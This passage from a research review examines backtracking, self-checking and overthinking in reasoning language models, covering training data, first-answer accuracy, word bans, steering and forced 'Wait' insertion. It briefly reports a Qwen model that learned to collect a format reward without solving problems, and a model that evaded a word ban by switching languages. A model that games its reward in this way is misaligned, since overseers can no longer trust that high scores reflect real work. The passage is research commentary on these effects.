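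Weak evidence suggests that returning to a partial solution helps more than starting over. The model trained on one-backtrack Countdown examples, which teach it to keep its valid steps, reached 69.7% accuracy. The model that learned without examples, and tended to restart the whole calculation, reached 47.9%. But the two models also differed in other ways, including how much Countdown training they received. A direct test would prime one model with a series of complete attempts and a second model with returns to partial solutions, while matching the number of attempts and the length. Neither study included that comparison.

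If the habit works by allowing more attempts, it should help much less on tasks where a model can't easily check its answer.

### Other tasks and model families

Gandhi and colleagues sometimes describe the behaviours as necessary for this kind of improvement, which is too strong as a general claim. On Arc 1D, models learned best from examples with no backtracking. In many runs in Kou and colleagues' survey of the word "wait", accuracy rose sharply while the word stayed almost absent, though a model can backtrack without using it.

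A model may also acquire the behaviours during reinforcement learning. *PersRM-R1* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge which of two responses better suits a particular person's style. The researchers observed only one of the four behaviours, subgoal setting, after supervised fine-tuning alone, but observed all four after reinforcement learning. This suggests that a habit doesn't have to be visible on a task before reinforcement learning. However, the Qwen family already showed these behaviours on Countdown, so reinforcement learning may have extended an existing habit to a new task.

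Other studies have looked for the behaviours in models after training, with less encouraging results. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, each with a different instruction, such as to reason step by step, make a plan or write code. Average accuracy across mathematics, science and coding benchmarks rose from 40.6% to between 44.0% and 47.6%. How often the trained models used the four behaviours did not correlate well with their accuracy, and the most accurate model wrote the shortest responses. But there were only five models and their accuracies differed by less than 4 points, so there was little variation to explain. All five also started from the same base model, with the same initial habits.

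Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, examined problems that a model could solve only after reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o to record which behaviours appeared in the new correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, planning was common, while verification and backtracking barely appeared in mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from reasoning traces, verification appeared fairly often but backtracking was much less common. Zhang and colleagues treat these frequencies as each behaviour's contribution to success, but a behaviour can appear in every solution without helping, or appear rarely and still be decisive. The frequencies also describe models at the end of training, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' claim is about the habits a model has at the start.

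The habit is not enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. In a smaller experiment, Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned readily on Countdown. Its average accuracy fell from 31.9% to 24.5% with the usual instruction to think first, and to 13.2% with the instruction to plan, under which it solved none of the MATH-500 problems. Half of the reward was for using the right format, whereas Gandhi and colleagues gave only a small bonus for this. Under the planning instruction, the model had learned to collect the format reward without trying to solve the problem.

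## Does further checking correct mistakes, or only add length?

A trained reasoning model often keeps working after it has reached an answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an extreme example in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview what 2 plus 3 is, it had the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901, arriving at the same answer thirteen times. It counted objects, checked by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. The paper calls this overthinking, which means spending more reasoning on a question without improving accuracy, or while reducing it.

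To see how often later work added anything, one study divided responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into "solutions", stretches of text that each reach an answer. The responses were to problems from three sets, ranging from primary school arithmetic to MATH-500. Among responses that contained a right answer anywhere, more than 92% had it in the first solution. Later solutions often repeated an earlier strategy, and the second in particular tended to recheck the first in the same way.

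In up to 8% of those responses, though, the right answer came later. The measure also doesn't count cases where the model had the right answer and then dropped it, so it can't measure the net benefit of continuing.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this by shortening some of QwQ's own correct responses and training the model to prefer them to its longest ones. When the preferred versions stopped at the first right solution, the model scored 91.0% on MATH-500 with about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 93.0% and 2,400 tokens before training. When they kept one more right solution as a check, it scored 92.8% with 1,300 tokens. They concluded that hard problems need some reflection, but the 1.8-point difference between the two trained models is only nine problems out of 500. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with one check solved 13 of the 30 problems, one fewer than the original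 model, using a little over half as many tokens. Most of the extra text could therefore be cut with little loss of accuracy, though tests this small could easily miss a loss of a few points.

### What models do after the first answer

In a much larger study, *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line that stated an answer or came within one trivial step of it. Human reviewers checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%.

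Kang and colleagues define reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. They call a reflection confirmatory if the next answer repeats the previous one, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most models fewer than 2% were corrective. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that few traces from 32-billion-parameter models contain more than one distinct answer.

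These percentages make correction look rarer than it is, because they are calculated per reflection instead of per trace. If a model corrects its first answer and then confirms the new one five times, only one reflection in six is corrective, even though checking fixed the answer. Checking also can't correct anything when the first answer is already right.

A more informative test compares the accuracy of the first candidate answer with that of the final one. By that measure, reflection added 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and used 17–48% of the tokens. The gain varied a lot between benchmarks. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results. The last column is the net reduction in errors, after subtracting right answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

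| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC (an easier competition) | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

### When a small average gain matters

An average over all questions includes many that the model would have got right without checking. Suppose a model's first attempt is right on all 800 easy questions and on 100 of 200 hard ones. If checking corrects 15 of the 100 wrong answers without spoiling any correct ones, overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on the hard questions rises by 7.5 points.

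Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 5.2 points, which cut its error rate by two thirds, from 7.8% to 2.6%.

However, the gains did not grow with difficulty. They were small on both AIME sets, even though the models had many wrong answers to correct. A model may fail to correct an answer on a hard problem because the misunderstanding that caused the error also affects the check. If so, checking helps most when the model has made a slip on a problem it can solve, and much less on problems near the limit of its ability.

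Scoring may also explain part of the pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers, which a program can easily match, but answers on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 can be expressions or have several parts. If a model finds one of two solutions and then the other, the first candidate counts as wrong and the second as a correction, even though the model was only completing its answer.

Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. When they added a second small model that predicted from the question alone whether to allow more candidates, accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 3.8, and token use fell by 24.5%.

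The loss without this second model was largest on the AIME, at 4.2 points for 2024 and 5.8 for 2025. In the earlier comparison of first and final answers, reflection raised the same model's score on those problems by only 0.4 and 2.9 points. The detector probably stopped some traces before they reached a real answer. It judged one sentence at a time, so a long trace gave it many chances to make that mistake. The stopping experiment may therefore exaggerate the value of reflection on hard problems.

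### Backtracking before the first answer

The study leaves out everything that happens before the first candidate answer. If a model tries four approaches, abandons three and then states its first answer, Kang and colleagues would count all of that as the first try.

This omission matters most on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B took about 10,700 tokens to reach its first answer, roughly three quarters of its reasoning. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's study of the same model and problems, with a fairly low threshold for counting a backtrack, the first one typically came about 2,000 words into correct traces (median length about 5,800) and 3,000 words into wrong ones (median about 14,900). Backtracking therefore usually began in the first third or so of a trace, probably well before any answer.

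Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to get the answer right on the first attempt. But the results would look the same if the models had instead become better at abandoning bad approaches before stating an answer.

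The distinction between rechecking an answer and changing approach also explains why studies seem to disagree about difficulty. Both Chen and colleagues and Kang and colleagues found more repeated answers on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the harder 2024 AIME. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models switch approach more often on harder problems and in wrong responses. A model soon finds an answer to an easy problem and spends its remaining tokens rechecking it, whereas on a hard problem it changes approach while still looking for an answer.

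### Why checking can help as training data

If most checking changes nothing, why do traces full of it make good training data? To investigate, Kang and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cut after the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the original model write a conclusion for each. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version.

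Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 questions, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405. The models still did better when trained on fewer questions with more checking. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from training on the sixth cut instead of the first.

| Source of the traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From later reflection |
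|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Most of the gain came from better first answers. With the Qwen3-8B traces, the models took about as many tokens as before to reach their first answer, so longer thinking before that answer does not explain the gain. They also wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace, but this added almost nothing to accuracy. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways to solve the same problem, and that the model learns from this variety.

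The experiment doesn't show whether dead ends are useful training data, because all six versions kept any that came before the first answer. Most of the text added in the longer versions presumably confirmed an answer that was already right. So extra confirmation helped more than extra questions in this experiment, unlike in the puzzle experiments.

A second experiment tested the effect of training on traces that contain corrections. For about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had two Qwen3-8B traces, one with at least one correction and one in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets, using the trace with a correction for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems. After training, accuracy ranged from 25.6% to 27.3% for Llama and from 43.1% to 44.8% for Qwen, with no trend in either. The models also became no better at correcting themselves. When a candidate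 answer was wrong, the next one was right only 4–6% of the time, whatever the mix.

This is good evidence that training a model on traces chosen because they contain corrections doesn't teach it to correct itself. However, the training sets may have differed only slightly, because a trace needed just one correction to qualify, and that could be a few words in thousands of tokens of otherwise similar text.

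*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* suggests, however, that training on shorter traces improves accuracy. Michael Hassid and his co-workers had QwQ-32B write ten responses to each of 1,000 questions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest, the longest or a random response to each question. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 57.9% with the shortest traces, 56.3% with random ones and 56.0% with the longest.

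Kang and colleagues varied how much of each trace they kept after its first answer, holding the total amount of text fixed. The Meta-led group instead chose between different traces for the same questions, and the longest of ten traces probably contains more wandering before an answer, as well as more checking after it. The group's models also differed by less than 2 points on 90 test questions, so the evidence that short traces train better models is weak.

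### Shorter traces and late reversals

The evidence that shorter traces are more often right is much stronger. In the same study, the researchers drew 20 traces per question from four reasoning models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. All three traces answer the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. The table gives average accuracy on the three competitions.

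| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

A trace can be long because the model went wrong early and kept searching, so the table doesn't show that cutting a long trace short would improve its answer. Hard questions also need longer traces. Right answers from the distilled R1 model took an average of 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of questions and 14,400 on the hardest third. A limit of 10,000 tokens would remove many wrong traces on easy questions, where they averaged 13,700 tokens, but also many right ones on hard questions.

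The finding is still useful when there is enough compute to run several attempts at once. Stopping all of them when the first three finish, then taking a vote, was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote at the same compute. This favors restarting over continuing a long search, at least in that setting.

The timing of a model's backtracks may matter more than their number. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are associated with success, and late clusters of reversals with failure. They grouped backtracks into a cluster when each came within 500 words of the one before. On the 2024 AIME, correct traces averaged about 1.9 clusters of two or more backtracks, and wrong traces averaged 4.8. Wrong traces also averaged more clusters in 11 other combinations of model and dataset, although the difference was often much smaller on science questions.

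Length accounts for much of this. Dividing the average number of clusters by the median length gives about 0.33 per thousand words for correct traces and 0.32 for wrong ones. At a stricter threshold, the rates are 0.21 and 0.27, so wrong traces have a somewhat higher rate of serious reversals, but the gap is much smaller than the threefold difference in the raw counts. The earlier first backtrack in correct traces is also partly a result of length, because a short trace can't have its first backtrack late. Measured as a share of the trace, the first backtrack comes later in correct traces.

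Length alone can't explain the rise in reversals near the end of wrong traces, described earlier, because the rate per line also rises. However, the main comparisons pool all the questions, so they don't separate the effect of late reversals from that of question difficulty.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also built a filter that predicts failure from the backtracking so far. After 2,000 words, it discarded 22% of traces on the 2024 problems and 27% on the 2025 ones. Accuracy among the rest was 73.5% and 64.5%, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% for all traces, so the filter was hardly better than discarding traces at random. Early backtracking is therefore a very weak predictor of whether a trace will fail. They call the result a large improvement because they compare it with a rule that discards every trace longer than 2,000 words. After 12,000 words, the filter raised accuracy to 79.4% and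 69.3%, but simply discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words did slightly better.

Traces with too little backtracking can also end in wrong answers. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted traces into trees, adding a branch whenever the model returned to an earlier step. They trained a classifier to predict whether the answer was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, predictions based on length alone were 67–72% accurate on average for the five models, and using the trees raised accuracy by about 5.6 points.

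They looked for the parts of each tree that most influenced the classifier and found four patterns in the wrong responses: too many branches from one step, too many thoughts about the same step, a long run with almost no branching, and a jump over several steps. If both too much and too little branching are associated with failure, the overall correlation between backtracking and accuracy could be close to zero even when the right amount matters a great deal. However, they counted these patterns in 100 wrong responses and reported no matching count for right ones.

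Their test on coding problems is more convincing because it compares answers to the same question. When the classifier chose among ten responses from a 32-billion-parameter model, 61.5% of its choices were right, compared with about 57% for always choosing the shortest. The shape of a trace therefore helps predict whether the answer is right beyond what its length can, though this test can't separate backtracking from the other features of the tree.

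### Accuracy as reasoning gets longer

More recent work measures how accuracy changes as the same model reasons for longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter R1 model with different token budgets on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000, then fell to 53.1% at 16,000. For every wrong answer it corrected, the model changed 0.28 right answers to wrong ones at the smallest budget and 2.84 at the largest.

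Accuracy rises far more early on than it falls later. The fall of 2.5 points is about five of the 198 answers, which alone would be weak evidence of harm. Harm is more credible because the ratio of spoiled to corrected answers rises steadily. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists other studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. In one of them, by Wu and colleagues, the best length was shorter for more capable models, so probably no single amount of reasoning suits every model.

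*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) estimates how much accuracy models lose by continuing to reason. It compares full traces with an ideal rule that stops each trace as soon as its answer is right. The ideal rule does better, so models sometimes reach a right answer and then change it to a wrong one. But applying the rule requires knowing the right answer, and the rule counts every lucky guess as correct. A model that made a new random guess among four options at each of five points in a trace would be right at least once 76% of the time. The gap between the rule and the full traces is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that better stopping could add.

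*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) proposes a finer measurement. The method cuts one trace at many points, measures accuracy at each, and compares the full trace with the earliest cut that has the highest accuracy. This shows where further reasoning stopped helping. But because that cut is chosen for having the highest accuracy, the full trace can never score higher, and random variation alone will make further reasoning look somewhat harmful.

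Models think longer when they are struggling, but assigning the length of reasoning avoids this problem. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) used prompts to assign it. On questions with no determinate answer, where the right response is to recognise this, accuracy was 77.1% when the model answered directly, 66.5% with the shortest reasoning instruction and 62.1% with the longest. On control questions with an answer, the average change was under 2 points. Most of the fall came from asking for any reasoning at all, so the result is better evidence about when to reason than about how long to keep checking.

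### Revision in a model that reasons without words

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* reports 34% higher accuracy for cases in which a model revised its answer, which makes the gains from checking written answers look small. Jasmine Cui and Charles Ye studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state repeatedly through the same layers. Because of how the model was trained, they could read an answer after every pass and track how the leading answer changed over 30 passes. They tested it on 260 four-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and it revised its answer in 32% of cases.

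The 34% is probably a relative difference. The revisions ended on the right answer 52% of the time. If the other cases were 34 percentage points less accurate, they would be right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A relative difference would put them at about 39%, a gap of about 13 points.

This is still a correlation, because Cui and Ye changed the wrong options to make questions easier but never prevented or induced a revision. The cases with and without a revision may differ in other ways. For instance, a tempting wrong option may lead only at first on questions where the model has the necessary knowledge, but stay ahead on questions where it doesn't. Revisions would then be most common where the model had that knowledge, so cases with a revision would be more accurate even if the revision were only part of the reason.

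Comparing the same cases before and after revision would be better, and the published breakdown almost allows this. Of the abandoned answers, 72% were the most similar wrong option, 22% the second most similar, and 6% the least similar. These shares add up to 100%, so the breakdown includes no abandoned right answers. If the model never abandoned a right answer, revision could not have lowered accuracy. But if Cui and Ye left such cases out, we don't know how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones. Either way, the breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so the chance of picking the most similar one at random is one in three, not the one in four that they use for comparison.

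Even a large benefit here would be compatible with the small gains in *First Try Matters*. The latent model's revisions include early leanings that a model reasoning in words might never write down as an answer, so they are closer to the backtracking that Kang and colleagues didn't measure. The latent model also had more mistakes to correct. By the figures above, it was right about 43% of the time, whereas most of the models in Kang and colleagues' study got about 80% or more of their first answers right.

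## What happens when backtracking is blocked or forced?

Experimenters who block or force backtracking while a model is running control when it happens, so they avoid the main problem with comparing finished traces. But every available tool for doing this also changes something besides backtracking.

The simplest methods ban or force particular words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and samples from them. A program can ban a word by setting its score so low that the model almost never picks it, or force a word by adding it to the text and letting the model continue. Steering adds the same set of numbers to the activations at one layer as the model writes. In resampling, a researcher cuts a trace just before a chosen sentence, has the model write many new continuations, and compares them with continuations that keep the sentence.

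| Intervention | What it changes besides backtracking |
|---|---|
| Banning words | Blocks ordinary uses of the same words, and shortens traces, so that more of them finish within the length limit |
| Inserting "Wait" | Gives the model extra text to work in, at a point where nothing in its reasoning called for a change |
| Steering activations | Shifts whatever else the direction represents, and garbles the text if it is too strong |
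| Resampling | Changes everything after the cut, and the new text may backtrack too |

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, tested NoWait, which bans a model from using certain words. They chose the words from those that appeared frequently in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "double-check", but also many ordinary words, such as "but", "however", "maybe", "now", "other" and "any". The ban covers every token that contains a listed word, though the researchers exempted accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh").

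The model can also get around the ban. In one published trace, about a video of a pendulum, it writes the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other" in the middle of English sentences. A model that can replace "any" can presumably also reconsider a step without writing "wait". Wang and colleagues accept that models still check their work under the ban. On one competition problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and checked its solution in both equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. NoWait therefore tests the effect of removing the words, and we don't know how much backtracking it removed.

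The table compares models trained with reinforcement learning to distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces. It shows accuracy before and after the ban, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Reinforcement learning | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–29% |
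| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 73.3% | 78.0% → 61.3% | 18–29% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5% → 94.5% | 77.3% → 72.7% | 74.6% → 60.0% | 15–38% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8% → 95.5% | 70.0% → 65.3% | 70.0% → 56.7% | 23–44% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | 71.5% → 72.0% | 39.3% → 30.7% | 44.7% → 33.3% | 19–38% |
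| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0% → 72.0% | 34.7% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 31.3% | 7–40% |

For the three models trained with reinforcement learning, most of the changes are too small to interpret, since two points on the AIME are three answers out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from more traces finishing within the 32,768-token limit, because traces that reached it counted as wrong. When the researchers prompted the same models to answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell by 9 to 56 points. These models clearly depend on the written reasoning, but the banned words seem to matter little, at least in mathematics.

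The distilled models lost 5 to 9 points on AIME 2024 and 9 to 17 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned the words as part of the structure of a long argument, so removing the words breaks that structure. *BODHI* (2026) provides some evidence that the type of training matters. It added an irrelevant step from another problem to the end of partial mathematical solutions, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning recovered more often than their distilled counterparts, by 4 to 7 points in three models and by 29 points in Qwen2.5-32B.

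I would not lean too hard on the contrast in the NoWait table, though.

Before the ban, the three distilled Qwen3 models scored 70–78% on the 2025 AIME, higher than the much larger Qwen3-32B at 67%. After the ban, the larger models scored higher. If chance lowered Qwen3-32B's starting score or raised those of the smaller models, it also exaggerated the difference between their losses. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Qwen3-32B lost 6 points, about as much as the 14B and 8B models, so reinforcement learning did not protect it there.

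### Narrower bans

If most reflections only confirm an earlier result, a better intervention would remove those and keep the rest. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that distinguishes the two kinds in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. (This group, led by Kaiyuan Liu, is different from the two Liu groups in earlier sections.) They had a larger model label the reflections in a small model's solutions to 500 problems. Reflections that only affirmed earlier work tended to begin with a less probable word than other reflections did. At that point, the small model's probability was often split between reflecting and moving on.

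The researchers therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero when it falls below a threshold, such as 0.3, and otherwise leave it unchanged. This shortened outputs by 8.4% in Qwen3-32B and by up to 18.7% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they report no loss of accuracy. The savings are smaller than NoWait's, as expected, because the rule keeps the more probable uses of "wait".

The separation is imperfect because the two probability distributions overlap. The group's opening example also shows why removing a self-affirming check isn't always harmless. The model has to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf, with each subject kept together. At the "Wait" that the researchers classify as self-affirming, it starts to compare two approaches, then settles on 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and writes that this is correct. The right answer is 2 × 3! × 5!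 = 1,440, since the two blocks of books can go in only two orders. This check missed the error, so removing it would not have hurt the answer, but the model needed a working check at that point.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, which linked frequent changes of approach to wrong answers, proposes a penalty on switching. For a while after the model starts an approach, a program lowers the scores of words that usually introduce another one, such as "alternatively". The model can still switch if those words score high enough despite the penalty. The study reports that this improved accuracy on difficult problems, which suggests that models sometimes leave a workable approach too early. Because the penalty mostly delays switching, the gain isn't evidence that models should never switch.

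### Is the remaining half the useful half?

*Backtracking is Decorative* makes the strongest claim against backtracking, concluding that it is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. The researchers found an internal signal that drives backtracking and appears before the model writes "Wait" or "Actually". Removing this signal roughly halved the rate of backtracking without changing accuracy. The result held across several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning.

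The result is good evidence that much backtracking is unnecessary, but weaker evidence about backtracking as a whole, because half of it remained. The remaining half could have preserved the benefit in at least three ways.

The intervention may have removed mostly backtracks that would not have corrected a mistake. Backtracks that were already improbable are the easiest to prevent, and Kaiyuan Liu's group found that the less probable uses of "wait" tend to be the affirming ones. The paper's account of the mechanism also makes this plausible. In the one model that the researchers mapped in full, the decision to change course depends partly on an internal evaluation of whether the reasoning is correct. If that evaluation is reasonably accurate, the most probable backtracks should come after real mistakes, and those may be the ones that survive the intervention. This is speculation, and an intervention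 that damaged the evaluation itself could have the opposite effect.

Another explanation is redundancy. Suppose a model has eight independent chances to notice a mistake, each with probability q. It then catches the mistake with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸, which is 99.6% at q = 0.5 and still 90% at q = 0.25. Halving the rate of backtracking would therefore remove only about a tenth of the corrections. In reality the chances are not independent, and a model that misses an error once is more likely to miss it again. But a trace with eight answer proposals clearly has some spare checks. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* also reports that backtracks come in runs, so preventing the first backtrack in some runs could halve the total count while leaving more than half of the runs.

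A real loss could also be too small to detect. In the study of candidate answers by Kang and colleagues, everything after the first answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. If halving the backtracking removed half of a 2-point benefit, accuracy would fall by 1 point. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a 1-point difference would need about 13,000 independent answers in each condition to reach two standard errors. Testing the same questions in both conditions reduces this number, but a few hundred questions would still not be enough.

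Other work uses "decorative" in a slightly different sense. Zhao, Sun and colleagues argue that a model may write a verification step without using it in its internal reasoning, in which case the step can't correct anything. They also found a direction in the activations that makes the model rely on a step more or less. Some checks can be decorative while others are useful. Khullar and Panda take roughly this position in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, where they argue that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that its traces still contain more than the task requires.

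### What a more confident model fails to correct

To find out whether suppressed backtracks would have been useful, researchers need to examine cases where the model has just made a mistake. Cheng and colleagues examined such cases using their confidence direction. To compute it, they appended a sentence to each proposed answer asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then averaged the activations separately for 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence answers and took the difference between the two averages.

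Adding this direction after a mid-trace proposal makes the model more likely to stop. Averaged over three models, it removed about four later proposals and 1,300 tokens, while subtracting it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little either way, as expected when few traces contain more than one distinct answer.

The more informative test uses only questions on which the models' answers varied. The researchers took wrong proposals on questions the model had answered correctly in another trace, and right proposals on questions it had answered wrongly in another trace. They had the model continue four times from each proposal. The table sums the published counts for the three models.

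| Steering after the proposal | Wrong proposals that became right | Right proposals that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Towards confidence | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) |
| None | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 58 of 652 (8.9%) |
| Towards doubt | 136 of 744 (18.3%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |

Suppressing backtracking lost 24 corrections but also prevented 13 right answers from turning wrong. At these rates, steering towards confidence raises accuracy when more than about 62% of the proposals are right and lowers it when fewer are. The two effects can therefore cancel out, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

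These differences are small, and they come from continuations of fewer than 200 proposals of each kind. More than half of the lost corrections came from one model, Olmo 3 32B. The models' low correction rate without any intervention, shown in the first column, is a larger problem than the effect of steering. They corrected only about one in six wrong proposals, even on questions they were capable of answering.

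Steering from the first token reduced accuracy more. It shortened traces by 8–20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo's accuracy recovered to 79.2%. They suggest that too much confidence early on stops the model from backtracking at steps that determine the rest of the solution. That would fit the idea that backtracking before the first answer matters more than rechecking afterwards. But the AIME drop amounts to six answers out of 120, and delaying the steering made the distilled R1 model less accurate on the same problems.

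### Where the steering directions come from

A direction that controls backtracking can also show where the behaviour originates. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They ran both models on the same reasoning text and averaged each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the model's overall average activation to get one direction for each model.

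The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean they were identical). Adding either one to the fine-tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding either one to the base model did not. The base model therefore already represents something that the fine-tuned model uses as a cue to backtrack. The direction from the base model doesn't directly raise the score of the word "Wait", so it seems to stand for something more abstract. *Backtracking is Decorative* reaches a compatible conclusion for reinforcement learning, which is that most of the machinery is in the base model and training adds the part that combines it.

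None of this shows that the induced backtracking helps. Ward and colleagues measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm" in one fine-tuned model, and reported no effect on accuracy. In one of their controls, adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the real direction did, and the text stayed coherent. If noise disturbs the model's working, reconsidering may be a sensible reaction. In any steering study, the intervention may therefore increase backtracking partly by disrupting the model's working.

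### Forcing another look

In the best-known forcing experiment, from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a program appends "Wait" when the model tries to end its reasoning. Like a prompted second pass, this both lets the model reason for longer and cues it to reconsider, and it reveals little about the backtracks that a model makes on its own. Researchers still often cite the experiment as evidence for backtracking in general. Ward and colleagues, for example, cite it for a claim it can't establish, that backtracking explains a substantial part of the accuracy gap between base models and reasoning models.

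Cheng and colleagues ran a control that shows how much inserted text can affect a trace regardless of its meaning. They added a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", where a model had proposed an answer and would have continued with a word such as "Wait". This raised the share of traces that ended within 128 tokens by 16 to 44 percentage points. A neutral sentence, "So the answer is X", raised it by 6 to 24 points. Simply repeating the answer therefore accounted for between two fifths and two thirds of the effect. Experiments that insert "Wait" need a similar control, with a neutral phrase that also makes the model continue.

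Repeating the insertion gives diminishing and eventually negative returns. When Ghosal and colleagues (2025) forced a model to keep thinking, its accuracy rose at first and then declined. Constant rates of correction and error would not produce this pattern. If each extra round corrects a share c of the wrong answers and makes a share s of the right ones wrong, and these rates are the same for every question and every round, accuracy moves steadily towards c/(c + s). With the rates from the prompted second pass in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, Qwen2.5-7B would level off at about 67% and Llama 3.1-8B would fall to about 37%.

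Repeated reconsideration can raise average accuracy and then lower it only if questions differ in how they respond to it. Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Each round corrects half of the originally wrong answers that are still wrong, and spoils 5% of the originally right answers that are still right. Answers that change do not change back. Accuracy rises to about 87% after two rounds, because most of the mistakes are corrected quickly. By the sixth round it is below 80%, because few mistakes are left to correct but each round still spoils some right answers. In this example, the average effect of adding "Wait" depends entirely on how many times the model has already reconsidered, so a gain from the first insertion is consistent with a loss from the tenth.

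### Influence on the answer and improvement of it

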